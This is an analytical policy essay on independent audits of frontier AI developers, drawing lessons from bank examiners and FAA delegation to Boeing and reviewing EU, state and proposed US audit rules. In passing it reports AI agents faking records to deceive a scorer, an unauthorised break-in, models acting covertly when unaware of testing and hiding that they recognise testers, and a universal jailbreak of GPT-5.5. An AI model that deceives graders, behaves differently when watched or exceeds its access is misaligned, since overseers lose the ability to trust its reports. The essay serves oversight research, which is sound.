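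In October 2011, the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change this finding and fired her in May 2012 because she refused. The New York Fed denied firing her over the finding. A federal court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding who was right about Goldman's policy.

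Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, which ProPublica and *This American Life* reported on in 2014. In one recording, a senior supervisor called a Goldman deal with the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". After the team questioned Goldman about it, one examiner suggested reassuring Goldman that the questions were not necessarily criticism, so that it would keep disclosing such things.

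The recordings are better evidence of a deferential culture at the New York Fed than of why Segarra lost her job. They also show that examiners with a legal right to information can still want to stay on good terms with the people who supply it. METR admitted a similar concern in August, writing that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators. METR has more reason to worry than the New York Fed did, because Goldman could not have asked the Fed's examiners to leave.

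### Rotation

Regulators try to limit such closeness by moving examiners between banks. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *FDIC Could Better Address Regulatory Capture Risks* (2020) defines capture as a regulator acting in the industry's interest instead of the public's. The FDIC, which supervised about 3,300 institutions, had listed 11 ways to reduce the risk, including ethics rules and the rotation of examiners who lead inspections.

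In 2024, however, GAO found that the FDIC, unlike the other regulators, did not require case managers for large banks to rotate after a few years, even though they play a key role in examinations. Examiners at two banks were also concerned about managers who altered conclusions without consulting them. Rotating examiners would do little to prevent this if the same managers stayed in charge. In June 2026, GAO was still asking the FDIC to require rotation (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*).

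Federal law also requires senior examiners who leave government to wait a year before working for a bank they recently oversaw. Brundage and colleagues want similar cooling-off periods for AI auditors who go to work for a developer and for people who leave a developer to become auditors.

*Ready or not, bank examination is changing for good* (Campbell, 2026) described a proposal to reshape the CAMELS ratings as part of a much wider change in how examiners and banks work. In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). Examiners may therefore keep working inside banks with the same access but have less influence.

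### How Boeing's employees certify Boeing aircraft

Amodei has also used aviation as a model. In June he proposed mandatory third-party audits and a government power to block dangerous AI systems the way it grounds unsafe aircraft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground unsafe aircraft, but many of the people who check a new Boeing airliner for the FAA are Boeing employees.

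The FAA must approve the design of each new type of aircraft, and each individual aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. For a new design, the manufacturer writes certification plans that list the rules that apply and the tests or analyses that will show the aircraft meets them. The FAA then decides which checks to do itself and which to delegate.

The FAA used to appoint individual company engineers, who dealt directly with its staff. Since 2009, Boeing has run its own unit under a system called Organization Designation Authorization. Members of the unit represent the FAA when they approve work, but Boeing pays them and manages their careers.

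The main argument for delegation is that the FAA could not hire enough people to do all the work itself. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that taking the work back would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. Those 10,000 employees would be more than five times the 1,800 public staff that Stein and colleagues count in US aviation auditing. The manufacturer's engineers also know the aircraft better than anyone the FAA could send.

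The safety record gives this argument some support. US passenger airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 to January 2025, flying mostly aircraft certified under some form of delegation. Better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed, so the record cannot show how well the certification system worked.

### What investigators found about the 737 MAX

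Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Several investigations examined how the FAA had come to approve the design.

In 2016, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could operate at low speeds and move the aircraft's horizontal tail by as much as 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change. But key certification engineers, and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed, told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known.

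An AI auditor could easily make the same mistake if it judges an early checkpoint and never learns what the developer changed afterwards. OpenAI did warn METR that a bug might have affected the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max checkpoint METR was testing.

The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft cites a 2016 internal survey in which 39 percent of the Boeing representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also described a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. Some of Boeing's representatives knew about the result, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

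The FAA's oversight was also limited. The FAA office responsible for Boeing had about 45 people, while the Boeing unit had about 1,500, or roughly 33 for each FAA employee. The FAA at first delegated about a third of the MAX's certification plans, but by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA had the legal power to ground the fleet, and its own forecast was a strong reason to do so, but it waited until three days after the second crash.

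These findings do not prove that delegation caused the crashes. A separate committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended delegation in January 2020 and recommended improving it. Even if FAA engineers had done every check themselves, they might have approved MCAS if they had relied on the outdated description. Still, delegation gave Boeing's representatives two duties that could conflict, and left few people at the FAA to notice when they did.

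### Changes since the crashes

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the people who serve in units like Boeing's and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them. The law also requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, and it bars the FAA from delegating approval of certain critical or novel features until the agency has reviewed the assumptions behind them.

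The law improved the unit's position but did not make it independent. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit, but that managers could still retaliate against its staff, for example through pay decisions. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing. Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told Congress that the agency had been too hands-off and had focused too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspections.

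The FAA has kept the system, and in May 2025 it renewed Boeing's authority for three years. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations that included pressuring a member of the unit to approve a 737 MAX that the member had decided did not meet the standards. Two weeks later, it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787.

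Alternating weeks lets the FAA regularly compare its inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's staff, a comparison most AI audits lack. If the inspectors find many more defects in their weeks than Boeing's staff do in theirs, the FAA has reason to suspect that Boeing's staff are too lenient. A developer and an outside auditor could similarly take turns reviewing records of a model's internal use.

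### When governments audit directly

Stein and colleagues compared nine settings, including aircraft certification but not bank supervision. Their financial cases are company accounts and securities monitoring. They scored each setting from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on factors such as possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty of the risks, sensitivity of the information and the cost of checking a firm's claims. The table shows the seven settings for which they also estimated public staffing.

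| Setting | Average score | Public auditing staff | Public body's access to information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 2.66 | 40 | On demand |
| Aviation | 2.43 | 1,800 | On demand |
| Medical devices | 2.29 | 1,200 | On demand |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 1.86 | under 30 | If it suspects a problem |
| Securities | 1.50 | 30 | Limited |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | under 30 | Limited |
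| Company accounts | 1.43 | under 30 | If it suspects a problem |

Public bodies tended to take a larger part where the scores were high and a few firms dominated the market. Where there were many products and standard tests, as with radio devices, they left the checks to private auditors and oversaw the auditors. Based on this pattern, Stein and colleagues say a government should choose an AI auditor by asking first how dangerous, uncertain and secret the matter is, and then who has the staff and skills. They score advanced AI between 1.70 and 2.86, a range wide enough to support either approach.

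They also estimated how many staff each public body would have if its industry were as large as the US market for advanced AI, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. Aviation's ratio gives 600 to 900 people, and medical devices' gives 100 to 200. The ratio for power grids, where the score is lower, gives 250 to 400. Because the estimates vary so widely, they support the general claim that a government would need many auditors better than they support any particular number.

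Stein and colleagues describe who audits in each industry but state that they did not measure whether the audits work. In aviation, they classify public bodies as heavily involved in developing the methods, collecting the evidence and judging it, which is true of the FAA's legal role. But the classification would be the same whether the FAA does most of the checks itself or has delegated 79 of 91 certification plans. An AI regulator that copied aviation's division of responsibility would still have to decide how much of the work to keep.

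### What embedded AI auditors lack

A contract could give AI auditors some of the powers that bank examiners have. The developer could agree to give access to all records, to pay damages if it didn't, and to send disputes to an arbitrator. But a contract binds only the developers that sign it, and the parties can agree to weaken it at the next renewal. It also cannot make obstruction a crime.

Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank has examiners for as long as it is a bank. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, nevertheless described the access that Amodei promised in September as "permanent". Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which also acknowledges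 that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators. This funding may make the arrangement last longer. But Accenture's main business includes helping companies adopt AI, so it has more reason than a bank examiner to keep developers happy.

Rotation would be harder in AI than in banking because there are so few auditors. Suppose a new team needs three months to learn how a developer works. That is a quarter of its time if teams change every year, and about 6 percent if they change every four years. The longer term is more efficient but gives friendships more time to form. METR could swap its staff at Anthropic with staff at OpenAI, but they would bring a rival's secrets along with useful comparisons. Bank examiners move between competitors too, but they risk criminal penalties if they disclose what they learned.

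Embedded auditors also cannot stop a release. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models for Anthropic and OpenAI, said evaluators have no veto, 凤凰网 reported. They can make sure the company knows about a risk when it decides whether to release a model. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic made that decision itself and can decide when to resume.

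The FAA must approve an aircraft before anyone can sell it for airline use, while bank regulators let most business go ahead and step in when they see a problem. A delay by the FAA therefore normally keeps the aircraft on the ground, but a delay by a bank regulator leaves the risk in place. Requiring approval first is safer for a model that could cause irreversible harm soon after release. Approval before release would not cover a model the company already uses internally, and there an auditor would need something closer to a bank regulator's power to order a halt.

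Either power would put more pressure on the auditor. METR's reports can embarrass a developer but cannot delay its sales. An auditor who had to sign off before a model could be released would be in much the same position as the member of Boeing's unit whom a colleague pressed to sign in time for a delivery.

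## Laws and government tests that apply before release

Neither the European Union nor the three US states that regulate frontier AI developers require government approval before a model is released. The EU comes closest, with a voluntary code under which developers arrange outside evaluations before release. California and New York require disclosure, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. A bill in Congress would let a federal official suspend a dangerous model.

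### Outside evaluation under the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. It does not require them to hire an outside auditor (*AI Audits*, a 2025 memo comparing audit laws). The commitment to use outsiders comes from the Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts wrote as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). Developers can also show compliance in other ways (ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). By September 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the Code, while xAI had signed only its chapter on safety and security.

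That chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must evaluate its model for each risk and, with two exceptions, have qualified outsiders evaluate it too.

The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer already knows well. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must know of nothing else that would make it materially more dangerous. This suits a cheaper version of an existing model, but it should seldom excuse a developer's new best model, which will normally score higher than its predecessors. Any model released before the Code was published in July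 2025 can serve as the comparison, even if no outsider ever evaluated it, unless there are other grounds for thinking it unsafe.

The second exception applies when the developer searches early but can't find a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Only a few hundred specialists work on frontier safety evaluations, so a developer could plausibly search in good faith and still not find a qualified evaluator.

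To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience testing models, adequate security and, if it will see trade secrets, an agreement to protect them. It must also be independent of the developer in its finances, operations and management. It can still charge the developer a fee, but an auditor that earned most of its income from one developer would probably not qualify. The developer chooses the evaluator and explains the choice to the regulator.

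The Code offers evaluators better terms of access than most auditors have had. Where appropriate, the evaluator gets the model's internal activity, its word probabilities, its chain of thought and a version with as few safeguards as possible. The developer also supplies relevant training data, earlier test results, computing power and engineering support. It may not store or analyse the evaluator's tests without permission. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1.

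These periods could delay a release if a developer started late. A 20-day public call followed by a 20-day evaluation takes eight weeks, about half the usual interval between major models. A developer that recruited its evaluators during training would lose much less time.

The developer then decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable. It must normally give the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, a full report by the day of release. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim report by that day and the rest up to 15 business days later. The Office might therefore not see the detailed test results until three weeks after customers start using the model.

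The full report includes any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The Code lets evaluators keep control over publication but leaves existing confidentiality terms in place, so a contract could still let the developer redact an evaluator's findings.

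Researchers have firmer protection after a model's release than auditors have before it, and may have a stronger right to publish the same flaw. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. If the evaluators follow certain rules, the developer may not retaliate against them and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

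### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it and require a developer to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office has also opened a secure channel for people who work with developers to report violations. The channel could help someone at OpenAI who is not on the list of staff approved to talk to the embedded assessors.

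These powers are much stronger than METR's, but developers don't need the Office's approval to release a model, so an order to recall a dangerous one may come too late. The deadline for the full report also depends on a release, so there may never be a report on a model that a developer only uses internally.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of the risks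 from internal use of their models.

California's SB 53 does not require an audit, set a minimum testing period or let the state hold back a release. A company can comply by reporting that no outsider evaluated the model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it closer to California's law, and the two now have largely the same structure. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that prohibition, which was the closest thing to a release rule in either state.

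An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required an audit every year from 2030, and an earlier draft of New York's RAISE Act would have required an annual audit with a signed statement by the lead auditor. Legislators deleted both requirements in 2025. *AI Audits* describes the resulting laws as easier to implement and less risky for trade secrets, but dependent on developers' own reports about themselves.

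Illinois revived the idea of mandatory independent audits with SB 315, signed in July 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit them every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in January 2028, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

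These audits check only whether a company followed its own framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, also describes this limitation. Suppose a framework requires the company to test every new model for skills useful in making biological weapons. A compliance auditor can confirm that the company ran the test and acted on the score, but the company has complied even if the test was too easy. An annual audit may also come months after a model's release.

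### When developers must report an incident

In California, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours for an ordinary report.

The Hugging Face break-in did not trigger a report under California's law because the law counts a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. Someone could argue that this provision applied, since OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their records during a hacking test. But METR found that the agents mostly meant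 to deceive the scorer, and the developer is the first to decide whether an incident qualifies.

The EU's Code gives signatories two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (even if it hurts no one), ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats among its sponsors. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor as of September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

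The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of outside check. The first is an annual compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois. It would apply to frontier developers that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The developer could pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the audit's result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other.

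The second check would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The organisation would assess whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough and whether the developer follows them. Unlike the EU's deadline, this duty explicitly covers internal use.

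The assessor would have access on request to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, it would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This would be a major change from METR's work on Sol, when OpenAI reviewed the text before anyone outside could read it. The developer would publish a redacted copy within 30 days and explain each redaction. Federal or participating state officials could ask the Under Secretary to review any redaction they thought too broad.

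The bill also gives assessors a reason to report problems. The Under Secretary must revoke an assessor's licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. The bill protects assessors from most lawsuits, so the licence would be the main thing they stood to lose. They might recommend too many repairs to protect themselves.

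However, the developer would still choose its assessor. An assessor must be independent of the AI industry to get a licence, but the bill leaves the detailed rules on funding and conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. The Gujarat researchers expected reforms to work poorly if the client still chose its auditor.

Safeguards also count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model with a substantial chance of causing a disaster can pass. For example, a hypothetical model that would bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 5 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster passes on a simple calculation, because the expected loss is $50 billion. An assessor would have to estimate the benefits as well as the risk, and a specialist in deception or biosecurity has no special skill in estimating benefits.

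The assessments do not have to finish before a release. A company that releases a major model about every 110 days could release one or two between regular reports. If a new model invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the assessor would have to report this within seven days of reaching that conclusion. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time.

The government could stop a model only in an emergency. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have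 to justify the order. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

The bill's incident rule is broader than California's because a loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it had enough facts to reasonably believe one had occurred. OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in a day after discovering it, so the deadline might have made little difference in July. It could have mattered more in late May, when one OpenAI team noticed some of the agents' earlier unauthorised activity.

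Even if the bill passed quickly, assessments would take time to begin. If it became law on January 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due around the end of June. Developers would have up to a year after the first suitable assessor was licensed to retain one. If that licence was issued on the day the rules were due, the deadline would be mid-2028. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own obligations on audits, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

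In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a system closer to aircraft certification. Their bill would have made developers submit their most powerful models to a Department of Energy programme for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published Anthropic's confidential bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

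Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft require an imminent catastrophic risk, so on this point they differ mainly in who acts first. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can issue an order and defend it afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a court while the model stayed in use. A court hearing protects a company from a mistaken or political order, but it is poorly suited to an imminent risk. Dropping the licence would let more evaluators start work sooner, but it would also take away the main way to remove a bad evaluator.

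The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. That change would address the complaint about state laws, but the draft would still have the weaker power to block a model and no licensing.

### How the main rules compare

The table leaves out Illinois and Anthropic's draft. Illinois will add an annual compliance audit to duties much like California's, and Anthropic is revising its draft.

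| | EU Code | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A signatory's model with systemic risk | Training above 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million a year | Training above 10^26 operations; outside checks depend on revenue and AI spending |
| Timing of the outside check | Before release, with two exceptions | None required | Annual audit; assessment reports at least every six months |
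| Who picks the auditor | Developer | No required auditor | Developer, from licensed organisations for the larger assessment |
| Auditor's access | Model internals and a version with few safeguards where appropriate; usually at least 20 business days | No required access | Records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work |
| Publication | Full report to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Developer's framework and release report, with redactions | Redacted reports within 30 days; government can see the full text |
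| Power to delay or stop a model | AI Office can require repairs or a recall | None | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

### What compliance might cost

Neither the EU's Code nor the FRONTIER Act includes an estimate of what developers would spend to comply. Based on Brundage and colleagues' rough prices, a developer might spend $2.3 million to $2.6 million a year on one compliance audit at their lowest assurance level and two deeper assessments at $1 million each. A company just large enough to need a licensed assessor under the FRONTIER Act would be spending about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so the fees would be less than 0.1 percent of that.

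The true cost could be higher, because $1 million is the low end of the range for deeper assessments, and a delayed release could cost far more than the fees. But the fees alone are a weak objection to the bill. Its penalties for a violation that continued for three days could exceed the cost of a year of audits.

Developers also object to complying with several sets of rules at once. *AI Audits* suggests that they could avoid much of the duplication by keeping one file for each model, based on the EU report, and attaching whatever a state requires. This would work well for test results and frameworks, but deadlines would still differ, and a compliance auditor in Illinois would still have to do work that the EU's Code does not require.

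### The government tests of GPT-5.5

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test models, with the developers' permission. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 showed that a government finding may require little of a developer. The British institute tested the model's hacking skills and safeguards before release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The institute judged it the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

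OpenAI planned to release the model to the public anyway and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests, with fewer restrictions for users it had vetted. In six hours of expert work, the institute found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of requests. OpenAI changed the safeguards and reported that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every verified serious cyber jailbreak. The institute could not properly run the tests it needed to check that version, and OpenAI released the model.

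The institute's work was still useful. It found a serious flaw and reported it, which led OpenAI to make repairs, but there was no check on those repairs.

Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, though he acknowledged that the new safeguards might well have worked. His conclusion is slightly too strong, because OpenAI had used outside testers and could also monitor accounts for misuse. But the public knew of the testers' findings only through OpenAI, and their work was no substitute for a second attempt by the team that had broken the first version.

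OpenAI had no duty to wait for a retest or to follow the institute's advice. Under the EU's Code, it would have had to assess how well its safeguards withstood attacks and give outside evaluators adequate time. OpenAI would still have made the final decision, and the AI Office could not yet enforce the rules in April.

Developers also decide which governments get access. That same month, Anthropic was giving only US organisations and the British institute access to its unreleased Mythos model, and central banks and intelligence agencies in other countries worried that this put them at a disadvantage. Even the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, reportedly lacked access. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department had reportedly picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI, then changed its mind while he was joining and chose Chris Fall, a former head of the Department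 of Energy's Office of Science.

The British institute has since examined an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in more depth at least once, and could read the model's reasoning. Its access still depends on developers' consent. In the United States, developers have promised in the White House Accord to work with outside evaluators, but the FRONTIER Act's rules for audits and assessments give CAISI no role. The AI Office in Brussels is now the only one of the three bodies that can demand a model to test.

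## Whether an audit stage before release solves these problems

A government could go further than these laws by requiring an outside audit of every frontier model and forbidding release until the audit is finished. Experts favored this idea before there was much evidence about it. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks. Depending on the risk, 62 to 87 percent agreed that third-party audits before release would be effective, and 98 percent thought them technically feasible. But the survey assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it. These assumptions leave out most of the difficulties auditors have since encountered.

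The argument for a required stage has four premises:

1. A finished model stays the same, so auditors can repeat their tests and compare the results.
2. A deadline limits how much an audit can cost.
3. A developer that needs approval has a reason to cooperate.
4. A separate auditor can correct for an embedded one that has grown too close to the developer.

If all four hold, the stage would make audits better and keep their cost under control. Each of them is only partly true.

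### Repeating a test that the model recognises

An auditor can freeze a model's weights and run the same test a thousand times, which averages out the random variation in its answers. But if the model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, the average will still overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use, no matter how many times the auditor repeats the test.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 2 percent of the tasks it believes are real and in 0.1 percent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 percent of the auditor's tests, the auditor will measure a rate of about 0.5 percent, a quarter of the rate customers will experience. An audit can also overstate the rate. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for models' ability to recognise tests, points out that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have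 no consequences.

The best evidence that awareness of being tested affects models' behaviour comes from experiments that change that awareness. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Apollo found models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and less often when researchers added such reasoning. Some of the good behaviour in ordinary tests therefore occurred because the models were aware of being tested.

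Models have also become more likely to notice that they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that the rate rose from 1–2 percent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 percent in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. In May 2026, Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn runs, found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate it had yet observed (*Scheming research*).

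A low rate is not necessarily reassuring. Apollo warned in a statement quoted by Forkast, for example, that Sol's awareness might only have been "less visible to evaluators". Who runs the test may matter too. In August, Transluce found that models answered somewhat more cautiously when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employee (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, September 2026). The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person.

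One way to check a test is to compare it with real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentioned being tested in safety evaluations and in ordinary traffic. The rates were similar except in the jailbreak evaluation, though the report cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. The UK institute has used records of its own staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as examples of real use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that this helps distinguish signs of a test in the task from those in the software environment.

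Before release, auditors have no public traffic for comparison, but developers usually have records of internal use, and an embedded auditor is the outsider most likely to see them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce replied that random samples do not reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, so an auditor needs records of real use as well as tests designed to provoke problems.

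### Deadlines and changes after testing

A deadline limits the cost of an audit, but also how much the auditor can find. A developer can then benefit from handing over records late, because the auditor has less time to read them. METR, Apollo and CAISI already lack the time and access they need for rigorous testing, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a briefing from the policy institute IAPS.

If a new model would bring in an extra $20 million a week, delaying its release by four weeks for an audit would cost the developer $80 million, while the auditors might charge $1 million. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that such delay is the biggest practical objection to testing the final model, and that auditors could avoid it by working while the model is being trained.

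Launch dates also leave little time to check late changes. For example, the UK institute could not properly test the repairs to GPT-5.5's safeguards. A required audit stage could have made OpenAI wait for that test, which is one of the clearest benefits of such a stage.

But developers keep changing their systems after release. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes to the system around a model, such as its standing instructions, its filters, the tools it can use or the rules for choosing which model handles a request. Any of these can make an audit out of date within days, even if the weights stay the same. They also warn that a developer has many models and versions at once, so an auditor may approve the safest one and miss a riskier one with fewer safeguards.

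### What a developer gains by cooperating

A developer that needs approval before release has a strong reason to answer questions quickly. Requiring approval would also address a concern raised by Apollo Research, which wrote in September that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

However, a developer that wants to pass an audit may not want the auditor to find flaws. OpenAI told METR about Sol's misconduct during internal use at a time when METR had no power to delay the release. If METR had had that power, disclosing the misconduct might have cost OpenAI weeks of sales. A developer would also have more reason to pressure an auditor that could delay a release, as some Boeing managers pressured the employees who certified the company's aircraft.

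The rules would therefore have to leave developers worse off for hiding a problem than for admitting it. A regulator could refuse approval if a developer withheld evidence without a good reason, and could give developers more time to fix flaws they reported themselves.

### Whether a second auditor corrects the first

Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also said that auditors need access to people most of all, and that giving them a million documents is no better than giving them nothing.

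A separate auditor who has never met the staff can help, but only with flaws the auditor can find alone. The invented figures from the first section illustrate the possible benefit. Q, the chance that an auditor both finds and reports a flaw, is 0.38 for an arm's-length audit, 0.36 for an embedded audit with weak publication rights, and 0.72 for an embedded audit with protected publication. If two auditors err independently, the chance that at least one reports the flaw is 1 − (1 − Q1)(1 − Q2).

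| Audits | Chance that at least one reports the flaw | Person-weeks | Person-weeks per reported flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly protected embedded audit plus arm's-length audit before release | 60% | 70 | about 116 |
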